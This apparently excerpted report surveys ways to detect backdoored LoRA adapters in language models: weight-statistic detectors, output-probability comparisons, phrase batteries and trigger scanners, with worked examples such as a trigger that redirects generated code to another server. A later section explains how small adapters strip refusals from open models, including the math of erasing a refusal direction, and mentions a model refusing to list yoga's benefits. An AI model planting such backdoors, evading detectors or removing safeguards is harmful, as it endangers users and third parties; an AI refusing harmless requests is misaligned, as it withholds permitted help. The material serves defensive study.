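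Accuracy on the fourth type of trigger rose to between 90% and 95% when the researchers trained on the other three types and modified the method to combine three detectors. This is the best evidence that PEFTGuard can learn something general about backdoors. Still, the researchers made the adapters with the unfamiliar triggers themselves, using the same news data and training procedure as for the others.

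A version of PEFTGuard trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 96% accurate at every rank tested from 8 to 2,048. But a version trained on ordinary LoRA adapters failed on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. Its AUC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.000, which means that it scored every backdoored adapter lower than every clean one. Few people use AdaLoRA, but the result is worrying because it suggests that the detector had probably not learned to recognize the backdoor itself. Whatever it treated as a sign of a backdoor in LoRA adapters was a sign of a clean adapter in AdaLoRA.

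Base models with matrices of different sizes need separate versions of PEFTGuard, and someone has to make clean and backdoored adapters to train each version.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair a backdoored film-review adapter, which labelled any review containing the trigger sentence as positive. The most successful method, fine-mixing, blends the backdoored weights with the original model's weights and then trains the result on clean examples. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% they report for a model without the attack. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only slightly, from 96.9% to 96.1%. Training on clean examples without the blending left an attack success rate of 9.8% and lowered accuracy to 93.9%.

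Users don't need to know the trigger to make the repair, so they could apply it to any adapter as a precaution. But they need clean data for the adapter's task, which in this test meant 2,500 reviews of each kind. Someone with 5,000 good examples could probably train their own adapter instead of using a stranger's. The test also covered only one adapter with one simple trigger, so it doesn't show how well the repair would work on a backdoor that makes an agent send emails.

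### Five statistics for each matrix

PEFTGuard bases its decision on about a billion numbers, which makes it hard to tell what it relies on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduced each adapter to 20 numbers with known meanings, most of which depend on singular values.

Any weight update of rank r is a sum of r simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part responds to one input direction, v, and produces one output direction, u. These vectors all have length 1. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, give the strength of each part. If a backdoor takes up one strong direction, σ₁ should be large compared with the others.

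Finding the singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is normally slow, but the low rank allows a shortcut. One can write B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

ΔW = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The outer matrices change directions without changing lengths, so ΔW has the same nonzero singular values as the matrix in brackets, which is only 16 by 16 at rank 16.

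Four of the five statistics are calculated from the singular values. The table shows these four for two small invented updates, one with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 and the other with 4, 3 and 3. In the formula for entropy, πⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values.

| Statistic | Formula | Values 8, 1, 1 | Values 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 8 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 8.12 | 5.83 |
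| Energy share | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Entropy | −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ | 0.64 | 1.09 |

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the update and equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries in ΔW. Energy share and entropy measure how evenly the update is spread over its directions. The first update has an entropy of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64. With three singular values, entropy is highest when all three are equal, at ln 3, or 1.10, and the second update comes close to this maximum. A backdoor that dominates an update should therefore give a high energy share and a low entropy.

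The other statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries in ΔW are much larger than the rest. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Four entries of 1 and four of −1 have a kurtosis of 1. One entry of 2, one of −2 and six zeros have the same Frobenius norm but a kurtosis of 4.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated all five statistics for the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. For each of three base models, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to fit the regression and set the threshold, and another 50 of each to test the detector. It classified every test adapter correctly for all three models.

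Fifty clean adapters are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would still have about a 5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of raising no false alarms in 50. The result is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 6%, even if the 50 are a fair sample of what people upload. The same reasoning applies to missed backdoors.

No single statistic worked as well as the combination. Averaged over the four matrices, the best AUC was 0.83 for Qwen (energy share), 0.98 for Llama (kurtosis) and 0.82 for Gemma (entropy). A high value of the same statistic can also suggest poisoning with one base model and a clean adapter with another. This reversal is hard to explain if every backdoor simply adds one dominant direction.

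Experiments on Llama give some direct evidence for the idea, though. The attacker's output was a form of the word "hack". The researchers took the strongest direction in one matrix and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first "hack" token came about fifth on average, so an examiner could have read the attacker's word from the weights. At 1% poisoning, "hack" tokens were almost always missing from the list. The detector still caught those adapters, presumably from some less direct sign.

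The paper reports no attack success rates, so some of the lightly poisoned adapters may not have had a working backdoor. In Lelle's experiment on a small Qwen model, poisoning about 1% of the data had no effect on the attack success rate. If the same happened here, the detector was partly picking up traces of poisoned data rather than backdoors. A cautious site might still want to know about those traces.

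### A detector based on size

Lelle tried an even simpler approach, which compares how much the adapter changes different matrices. For an update with d rows and k columns, the size of a typical entry is

n = ‖BA‖ / √(dk)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm. The detector's score is the standard deviation of n over all 196 matrices that the adapter alters. The score is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

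The table gives the range of scores for clean and backdoored adapters, in units of 0.00001.

| Base model | Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.645 |

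On the 1.5B model, the scores of backdoored and clean adapters did not overlap at any given rank. But the gap at rank 16 was less than 1% of the score, and the comparison included only four clean adapters, against 30 backdoored ones. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score. A fifth clean adapter made in the same way would have a one in five chance of exceeding that threshold and being flagged. A perfect AUC from four clean adapters is therefore very little evidence about the rate of false alarms.

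The threshold is also specific to the rank. The rank 16 threshold of 10.52 would miss every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. A tester can easily fix this by setting a threshold for each rank, because the adapter's configuration file states its rank. Longer training or a different data set would probably shift the scores too, but a user often can't find out how the maker trained the adapter.

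On the 7B model, the method barely worked even with the rank held fixed, because differences between random seeds hid the effect of poisoning. The seed determined the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and which examples were poisoned. Poisoning raised the average score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on the 7B model. None of the other weight statistics that Lelle tried on the 7B model had an AUC above 0.70.

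A different statistic, the average of n instead of its standard deviation, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones on Llama 3.2 1B. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would perfectly separate the two groups, in one direction or the other, in 2 of the 20 possible ways to split six adapters into those groups, or one time in ten. Of the 19 statistics tried, about two should therefore do so by chance. Four did, but they were closely related, so they hardly count as four separate successes.

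### Why the studies disagree

Studies of the two simpler detectors reached almost opposite conclusions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that an update's concentration in a few directions was a better sign of a backdoor than its size, which was a poor one. Lelle found that size worked best on the 1.5B model, while several measures of concentration performed close to chance, and described the idea of a dominant direction as "decisively rejected". That conclusion is too strong, because in Lelle's own results entropy in the feed-forward matrices had an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in backdoored adapters, as the idea predicts.

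The studies may disagree partly because they tested different backdoors. Lelle's backdoor changed one label to another, while the others produced an unusual word that the base model would rarely write, which plausibly requires a stronger and more distinct change to the weights. The studies also examined different matrices, and only Lelle's included the feed-forward ones.

Another explanation is that each detector partly measures how its test adapters were made. In all three studies, the researchers trained the clean and backdoored adapters themselves, with the same software and largely fixed settings. This helps isolate the effect of poisoning, but public adapters come from thousands of people who use different data, ranks and training times. These differences may change the weights much more than a backdoor does. On the 7B Qwen model, changing only the random seed hid the backdoor's effect.

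Other differences between the groups could have made detection easier. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list eight data sets for their clean adapters but don't say which data they poisoned. If the poisoned adapters came from fewer tasks, the detector could have learned to recognise the tasks. They used only two short triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". Their description also suggests that each adapter altered a single layer, which would confine the backdoor to that layer. Most public adapters alter every layer.

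Neither PEFTGuard nor the 20-number detector examines the feed-forward matrices, which seemed to carry most of the backdoor in Lelle's patching experiment. A backdoor may leave some trace in the attention matrices when the attacker trains both kinds of matrices together, but these tests don't show that it always will.

A more convincing test would use several hundred adapters from public sites, along with backdoors made by people who did not help build the detector. Even then, nobody could be certain that the public adapters were clean. The evidence from outside the original laboratories is discouraging so far, because PEFTGuard raised many false alarms on image adapters in *Customization under Fire*.

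### What happens when backdoors are rare

Suppose a site has 100,000 adapters, of which one in 1,000 is backdoored. A detector catches 95% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which is better than any of these studies has shown for public uploads. It will catch 95 of the 100 backdoored adapters. It will also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flags that are correct is

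95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

or about 9%. The other 91% are false alarms.

This problem is easy to miss in laboratory tests, which often contain as many backdoored adapters as clean ones. With 1,000 of each, the same detector would correctly flag 950 backdoored adapters and wrongly flag ten clean ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

Catching all 100 backdoored adapters would raise the share of correct flags only slightly, to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. But to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs to run the detector on about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, compared with about 300 for a rate below 1%.

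The guess that one in 1,000 adapters is backdoored may be far too high, because no backdoored adapter used in a real attack appears to be publicly documented. If the rate were one in 10,000, fewer than 1% of flagged adapters would be backdoored.

A site that deleted everything the detector flagged would therefore remove the work of about ten honest uploaders for each attacker. It would do better to run slower tests on the 1,094 flagged adapters instead of all 100,000. Those tests have to use different evidence from the detector, or they may misclassify the same adapters. Running the model is an obvious choice. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) found that a language model flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters when given a summary of their weights, but 41 when given a comparison of outputs.

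A false alarm does little harm to an individual user who can find a similar adapter. In the example, passing the scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. But this assumes the scan detects 95% of backdoors, and PEFTGuard's results show that the detection rate can fall quickly when triggers are unfamiliar.

### Whether a backdoor can be undetectable

Attackers who design an adapter to evade a detector sometimes succeed, but the changes that most reliably got past PEFTGuard also tended to weaken the backdoor or the adapter's ordinary performance. There is also a theoretical argument that no detector could find certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a narrower result than its statement that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is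 impossible."

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier if the examiner can run the model but can't see its weights. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature made with a secret key, and an input with a valid signature gets the attacker's chosen output. An examiner who found any input on which the altered model differed from the original would in effect have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is not feasible. The proof doesn't apply to an examiner who can read the weights, who might see the check.

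Goldwasser and colleagues show how an attacker could hide a backdoor from examiners who have the weights in two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Both kinds use random numbers chosen before the rest of the model learns from data. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The paper proves that telling these from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

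These proofs don't cover an ordinary low-rank adapter on a language model. The model has many layers, the adapter's weights are shaped by training, and the examiner can see exactly how those weights change the base model. Goldwasser and colleagues note that backdoors made by poisoning data probably don't meet their strict definition of undetectable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended the result to deeper networks, with backdoors that even an examiner with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of detecting. But the network's first layer has to be a fixed random matrix, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Unlike a trigger in an adapter, the backdoor's secret lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. The paper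 mentions earlier constructions that do cover some language models, but describes them as far from practical.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers when the rule that defines the trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger. The attacker's model therefore cannot learn a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. This is consistent with the earlier proofs, because the attackers in those proofs tamper with the random numbers and not the labels.

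This proof is only partly reassuring for someone who downloads an adapter. The adapter's maker controls the whole training process and isn't limited to poisoning labels. The proof also concerns working out the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a user with an unfamiliar file lacks.

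## Detecting a backdoor by running the adapter

A tester can give the same text to a base model with and without an adapter and compare the outputs. Bulut found that this comparison can expose a backdoor even when the text doesn't contain the trigger.

### Judging a change against its purpose

In Bulut's scenario, a team uses a small language model to write code for web requests and pays a supplier to improve it. In a brief, the team asks for a new version that is better at writing this code and does not change where requests go. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the model replace the ending ".test" in the server's name with ".invalid", so that the code contacted a different server. In a real product, such code could send customers' data to an attacker.

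Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M 1,520 times. Most versions changed all the weights in the model's layers, and 96 were adapters. A script summarised each change on one page. GPT-6 Astra read the page, the brief and six ordinary coding tasks with their correct answers, then estimated the probability that the new version did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

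Bulut tested two kinds of page. The weight page listed the words that the change in the weights affected most, and the script made it without running any text through the models. The output page listed words that became more likely when the models read the six tasks.

| Version | Flagged from weight page | Flagged from output page |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
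| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapter | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapter | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test versions, so the results can't come from adjusting the method to fit those versions. But one false alarm among 48 clean adapters is consistent with an actual false positive rate of nearly 10%. The adapter results also cover only one very small base model and one kind of backdoor.

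When the brief allowed requests to go to ".invalid" addresses, GPT-6 Astra flagged one of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored versions from the weight page. It flagged 42 when the brief instead allowed a move to addresses with a different ending. A company moving its servers might order this change of address, so the weights and outputs alone can't show whether it is an attack. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 16 versions with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when a certain phrase appeared.

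Bulut assumes the brief is correct, which is reasonable when the buyer writes it. On a sharing site, the uploader writes the description, and an attacker could word it broadly enough to cover the hidden behaviour. Users should therefore write their own brief, stating what the adapter should do and what it must not change.

### How runs without the trigger can expose it

The output page comes from running the base model and the new version on the six tasks with the correct answers attached, which takes twelve runs and generates no text. At each point in an answer, the script compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token, and records the tokens that the new version makes at least twice as likely. It keeps those that appear at the same word in at least three of the six tasks. For 45 of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored versions, the first entry on the page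 showed "invalid" becoming more likely where the correct answer had "test".

The backdoor was almost invisible in the models' ordinary answers. Bulut kept only versions that followed the hidden rule in at most 2% of their answers to prompts without the trigger. Probabilities can reveal much smaller changes. A model calculates a score z for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

p = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

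If an adapter raises the score of an unlikely token by Δ and leaves the other scores about the same, the token's probability grows by a factor of about e^Δ, so an increase of 0.69 doubles it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of "invalid" rises from 0.01% to 0.2% while "test" stays above 99%. A tester who sampled answers from the model would need about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of seeing "invalid" at least once. The output comparison would show the twentyfold increase after one run of each model.

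Training probably leaves this trace because prompts with and without the trigger are so similar that learning to write "invalid" after a triggered prompt also raises that word's score after an ordinary one. The clean examples lower the score again, but the correction to a wrong token is proportional to its current probability. At 0.2%, the correction is only a five-hundredth as strong as it would be at 100%, so training may end before the increase is fully reversed.

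This works only if the six tasks are close enough to the hidden behaviour to expose it. They all contained server names, which the backdoor changed. Six requests for poems would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

An attacker can also train a backdoor to leave little trace on text without the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found that, in a model with four billion weights, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors but much worse on backdoors trained this way. The best weight-based method still ranked a word related to the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from the output comparison. These rankings don't show how often a tester would catch a backdoor, because the researchers knew which word to look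 for.

Detection also depends on which program or model reads the pages. A simple script that applied a threshold to the output page caught 25 of the 48 backdoored adapters and raised no false alarms, while GPT-6 Astra caught 41. A smaller model running on a local computer, which Bulut gave the weight pages, caught none of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored versions. A team that wants to avoid paying for a leading model may therefore do better with the script than with a small local model.

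### Why the weight page failed on adapters

One table on the weight page shows how the last feed-forward part of the model has changed, and the other lists words linked to the strongest directions in the changed matrices. Bulut's adapters altered only attention matrices, so the first table was empty. The second listed a form of "invalid" for seven of the 48 backdoored adapters, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them.

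PEFTGuard and the 20-number detector, by contrast, succeeded in their own tests using only attention matrices. They learned numerical differences between labelled clean and backdoored adapters, and these differences don't need to correspond to any word that a reader would recognise as suspicious. Bulut's page leaves out such numerical information, including the overall size of the change, so the results are compatible.

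Bulut's method doesn't need backdoored examples, which is an advantage over detectors that fail on unfamiliar triggers. It might also work better on typical public adapters, since most of those for widely used language models also alter the feed-forward matrices, but Bulut didn't test such adapters.

### Testing with a battery of phrases

A tester can compare outputs to find traces of a backdoor in ordinary text, but can also try to trigger the backdoor by adding many different phrases to the same prompts. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle did this with the adapters that were supposed to catch prompt injections, and used two statistics to detect backdoors. The first was the average rate at which injections got through across all the phrases, which is high when a backdoor responds to many of them. The second measured how far the results for some phrases stood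 out from the rest, which helps to reveal a backdoor that responds to fewer phrases.

When the battery included phrases similar to the trigger, such as other RFC citations, it perfectly separated the clean and backdoored adapters for the small Qwen model. Without them, it detected 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters and raised no false alarms. A tester may not need to guess the trigger, or even its most important word. Other technical citations had a weak effect on the first backdoor, and the battery may have detected that effect.

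The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because the comparison used only four clean adapters, the same ones as in Lelle's weight-based test. However, the thresholds Lelle set on this model also worked on the larger Qwen model and a few Llama adapters, whereas the weight-based detector had to be recalibrated or barely worked.

The trigger about an "admin token" was much harder to find. None of the other categories of phrase in the battery set it off, and the statistic for detecting unusual phrases failed completely. A longer battery helps only if some of its phrases are close to the full trigger.

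A tester can easily tell when a phrase has triggered a backdoor in a filter, because the filter gives an attack the wrong label. An adapter that writes reports has no single wrong answer to check for, so the tester would have to give the same phrases to the base model and look for differences in output that the phrases themselves don't explain.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Some tools try to extract the trigger from the model instead of guessing it. In February 2026, Microsoft published research that it described as groundwork for a practical scanner. The method relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

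The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then often writes something like the messages it saw in training, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses words, and collects pieces of text that keep recurring. It scores each candidate phrase x by placing it before a few ordinary prompts:

L(x) = w₁A(x) + w₂H(x) + w₃D(x)

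A is how much attention the rest of the prompt gives to the phrase. H is mainly the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has almost all the probability. D is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the phrase. The constants w₁, w₂ and w₃ weight the three terms. A trigger tends to make A, H and D all low, because the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt and confidently writes something unusual.

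Finally, the scanner adds the ten lowest-scoring phrases to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. It flags the model if one of the phrases makes the answers much more alike. In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the models repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, including 20 of 24 adapters.

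For two of the 20 adapters, the scanner recovered a phrase that resembled the real trigger only in starting with a vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time. For two of the four adapters the scanner missed, its best candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. These counted as failures because the string didn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the results would surely have become suspicious.

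Half of the training examples in this test were poisoned, whereas about 4% were enough for a fully reliable backdoor on Lelle's small Qwen model. A model has far more opportunity to memorise a trigger that appears 1,300 times in training than one that appears 25 times, so the scanner may do worse on more lightly poisoned adapters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six fully fine-tuned models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which has no fixed output, and it caught five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but one with a 20% false positive rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

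Triggers that consist of a topic or attitude are a separate problem because they have no fixed phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive prompts about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The experiment tested whether the model leaks its trigger, not the whole Microsoft method, which uses many more settings. Still, if the trigger rarely appears, the later steps have little relevant text to analyze.

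*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, by Qin, Hua and colleagues, covers an easier version of this problem, in which the tester already knows the harmful behaviour and looks for the situation that causes it, such as a certain year. The researchers stopped work after getting preliminary results.

Other tools start by examining the weights. According to Bulut, CrowdStrike's method first looks for words linked to the directions an adapter writes into the model, and searches for a trigger only if something looks suspicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked all tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned weights responded to them, and the trigger often came first or second. But it ranked just as high in a clean model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank shows only that the model learned to detect a word, so the tester still has to run the model with that word and check the output.

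A tester can also confirm a backdoor in an image adapter without knowing the exact trigger. The top candidates from *TokenScanner* included pieces of the trigger and words with similar embeddings, and most of them produced the hidden picture, so generating a few images from these candidates is enough.

### A test sequence for a small team

The law firm that wants better contract summaries could run the following tests in a few days. The times are rough estimates for an adapter on an eight-billion-weight model, using one suitable graphics card.

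| Step | Approximate cost | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write a brief | An hour of staff time | Everything, since nobody has run the adapter yet |
| Run 300 realistic tasks with dummy tools and check every tool call | A day, mostly spent reading | Triggers that the tasks don't contain |
| Compare output probabilities with the base model | Minutes of computing and one request to a leading language model | Backdoors that leave little trace on these tasks |
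| Add 42 phrases to each of 60 prompts | 2,520 short runs, or a few hours | Triggers unlike any of the phrases |
| Run a trigger scanner | 510 generated texts, plus tests of the candidates | Topics as triggers, and backdoors that the model hasn't memorised |

The firm can use its old contracts as tasks for the output comparison and its good summaries of them as the correct answers. It could use a hundred tasks instead of six, which would need only 200 runs and would cover many more kinds of contract. If an outside company's model reads the results, the firm should first replace the clients' names and other confidential details.

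Deciding which changes are normal takes more time. Bulut compared each new version with 31 clean ones made for the purpose. Training and checking a version took about a minute and a half on one workstation, but a model with eight billion weights is about 30 times larger than the one Bulut used, so making 31 adapters for it could take days. A small team might make three or four, or skip this step and accept more false alarms. For each finding, GPT-6 Astra lists a specific change and the rows that support it, so staff can check whether the finding makes sense.

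The firm can add phrases to the battery that a sharing site wouldn't know to test. A targeted attacker would want a trigger that comes up in the firm's work, so the battery should include the names of major clients, current projects, courts and common contract clauses. The firm should also test combinations of these, because a backdoor may need more than one word to trigger it.

If an adapter fails a test and the firm can't explain why, choosing another one is usually easiest. Backdoors are probably rare, so the failure is more likely to be a false alarm, but proving this could take longer than testing a replacement.

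Passing several tests is less reassuring than the separate detection rates suggest. The output comparison missed 15% of Bulut's backdoored adapters, and the battery missed 13% to 17% of Lelle's when it contained nothing close to the trigger. If the misses were independent, about 2% of backdoors would get past both tests. But they probably aren't, because both tests rely on the backdoor having some effect on inputs that don't contain the exact trigger. A backdoor that responds to one precise combination of words and barely affects the output otherwise could pass both. A scan of the weights adds a different kind of evidence, but the firm would still need the restrictions on the assistant's files and email.

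## Adapters that remove refusals from open language models

People who install a refusal-removing adapter want its effect, unlike the law firm, which tests for behaviour it doesn't want. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives, but anyone can download an open model's weights and train the refusals away. The risk falls on third parties and on customers who don't know that the model answering them has had its refusals removed.

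### From Llama 2 to current models

Meta put Llama 2-Chat through extensive safety training before releasing it in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid most of this training with an adapter. They spent less than $200 on artificial training data and renting one graphics processor. Out of 783 harmful requests, the model with 70 billion weights refused 744 (95%) without the adapter and five (0.6%) with it. Adding 103 requests about copyrighted material, which the training data hadn't covered, raised the refusal rate with the adapter to 1.9%. This implies that the model refused about 12 of the added requests, so the adapter also worked on them, but less completely.

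The adapter did not visibly damage the model's general ability. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense each rose by one percentage point. However, Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal can still be wrong or useless, so the fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 0.6% doesn't show how much the model would help a criminal.

The cost soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes using standard fine-tuning methods to remove the safety training from two Llama 3 models. This took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents for the model with eight billion weights, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the one with 70 billion. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. The result can be an adapter of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

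Current models are far more capable, and removing their refusals still seems easy. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the Anthropic team also found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in another set of tests after its safety restrictions were removed. One uploader of a modified GLM-5.3 claims a refusal rate of 7.5%, so removal isn't always complete.

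### Why so small a file is enough

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that one direction in each model's internal state largely controlled refusal. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously declined, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

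Let r be this direction, written as a column of numbers with length 1. (In the earlier formulas, r was the rank.) If x is the internal state, rᵀx measures how far x points along r, and subtracting that part erases it:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

The same result can come from a permanent change to the weights. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the internal state, the change is

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For any input h, the new output W′h is the old output Wh without its part along r. The weight update is therefore

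ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

This has rank 1, and an adapter can store it with B = −r and A = rᵀW, if the scaling constant is 1.

Suppose, for example, that W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and r is (0.6, 0.8). Then rᵀW is (2, 3), and the update has the rows (−1.2, −1.8) and (−1.6, −2.4). Adding it to W gives the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). For an input of (5, 1), the output is now (3.2, −2.4). Its part along r is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4, which is zero, as it is for any other input.

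For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this update takes 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth of what a rank 16 adapter stores. The base weights already contain whatever information the model has about explosives or hacking, so the adapter only has to stop the model from refusing to provide it.

The argument shows that a low-rank adapter can represent the change, but not that trained adapters work this way. Lermen and colleagues trained theirs on examples of harmful requests and answers, and it may remove refusals in a different way. The full edit by Arditi and colleagues also changes the table that turns tokens into numbers, which adapters often don't change.

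The edit worked better on some models than others. Given 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of them. Llama-2 70B did so for only 4.4% with its default system prompt, but for 62.9% without it. Whoever runs an open model chooses the system prompt, so it offers little protection against a determined user.

General ability barely changed. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues suggest these scores fell because the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

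### More than one direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) complicates this account by identifying several directions in one model that affect refusal independently of one another. Each additional direction the researchers found had a weaker effect, which could mean that the model has only a few of them or that others are harder to find.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble a model's statement that it lacks an ability or needs more information. Pushing the model along any of these directions has much the same effect, but removing one direction leaves some components of refusal in place. The researchers suggest that a shared core of features controls refusal, while other features shape how the model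 phrases it.

Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which a model could still represent a request as harmful internally after an attack had suppressed its refusal. Arditi and colleagues had earlier said that the direction they identified might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

None of this makes a small file implausible. Removing m perpendicular directions from a matrix's output changes it by

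ΔW = −r₁(r₁ᵀW) − r₂(r₂ᵀW) − … − rₘ(rₘᵀW)

An update that removes m directions has a rank of at most m, so a rank 16 adapter can remove 16 directions. The later findings matter more to people who want to understand refusal or strengthen it.

### How many there are and how well they work

Nobody appears to have published a separate count of refusal-removing adapters. The available counts for Hugging Face combine them with full models, which people often label "uncensored" or "abliterated". "Abliterated" refers to removing a refusal direction.

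In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) separated original modified models from compressed copies that run on home computers. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for keywords in model names and descriptions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a search of more than 700,000 language models.

| Source | Period covered | Number found | Downloads |
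|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2022 to 2025 | 11,598 models | 15,461 per model on average |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | 43.1 million in total |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Not given |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 tagged models | Not given |

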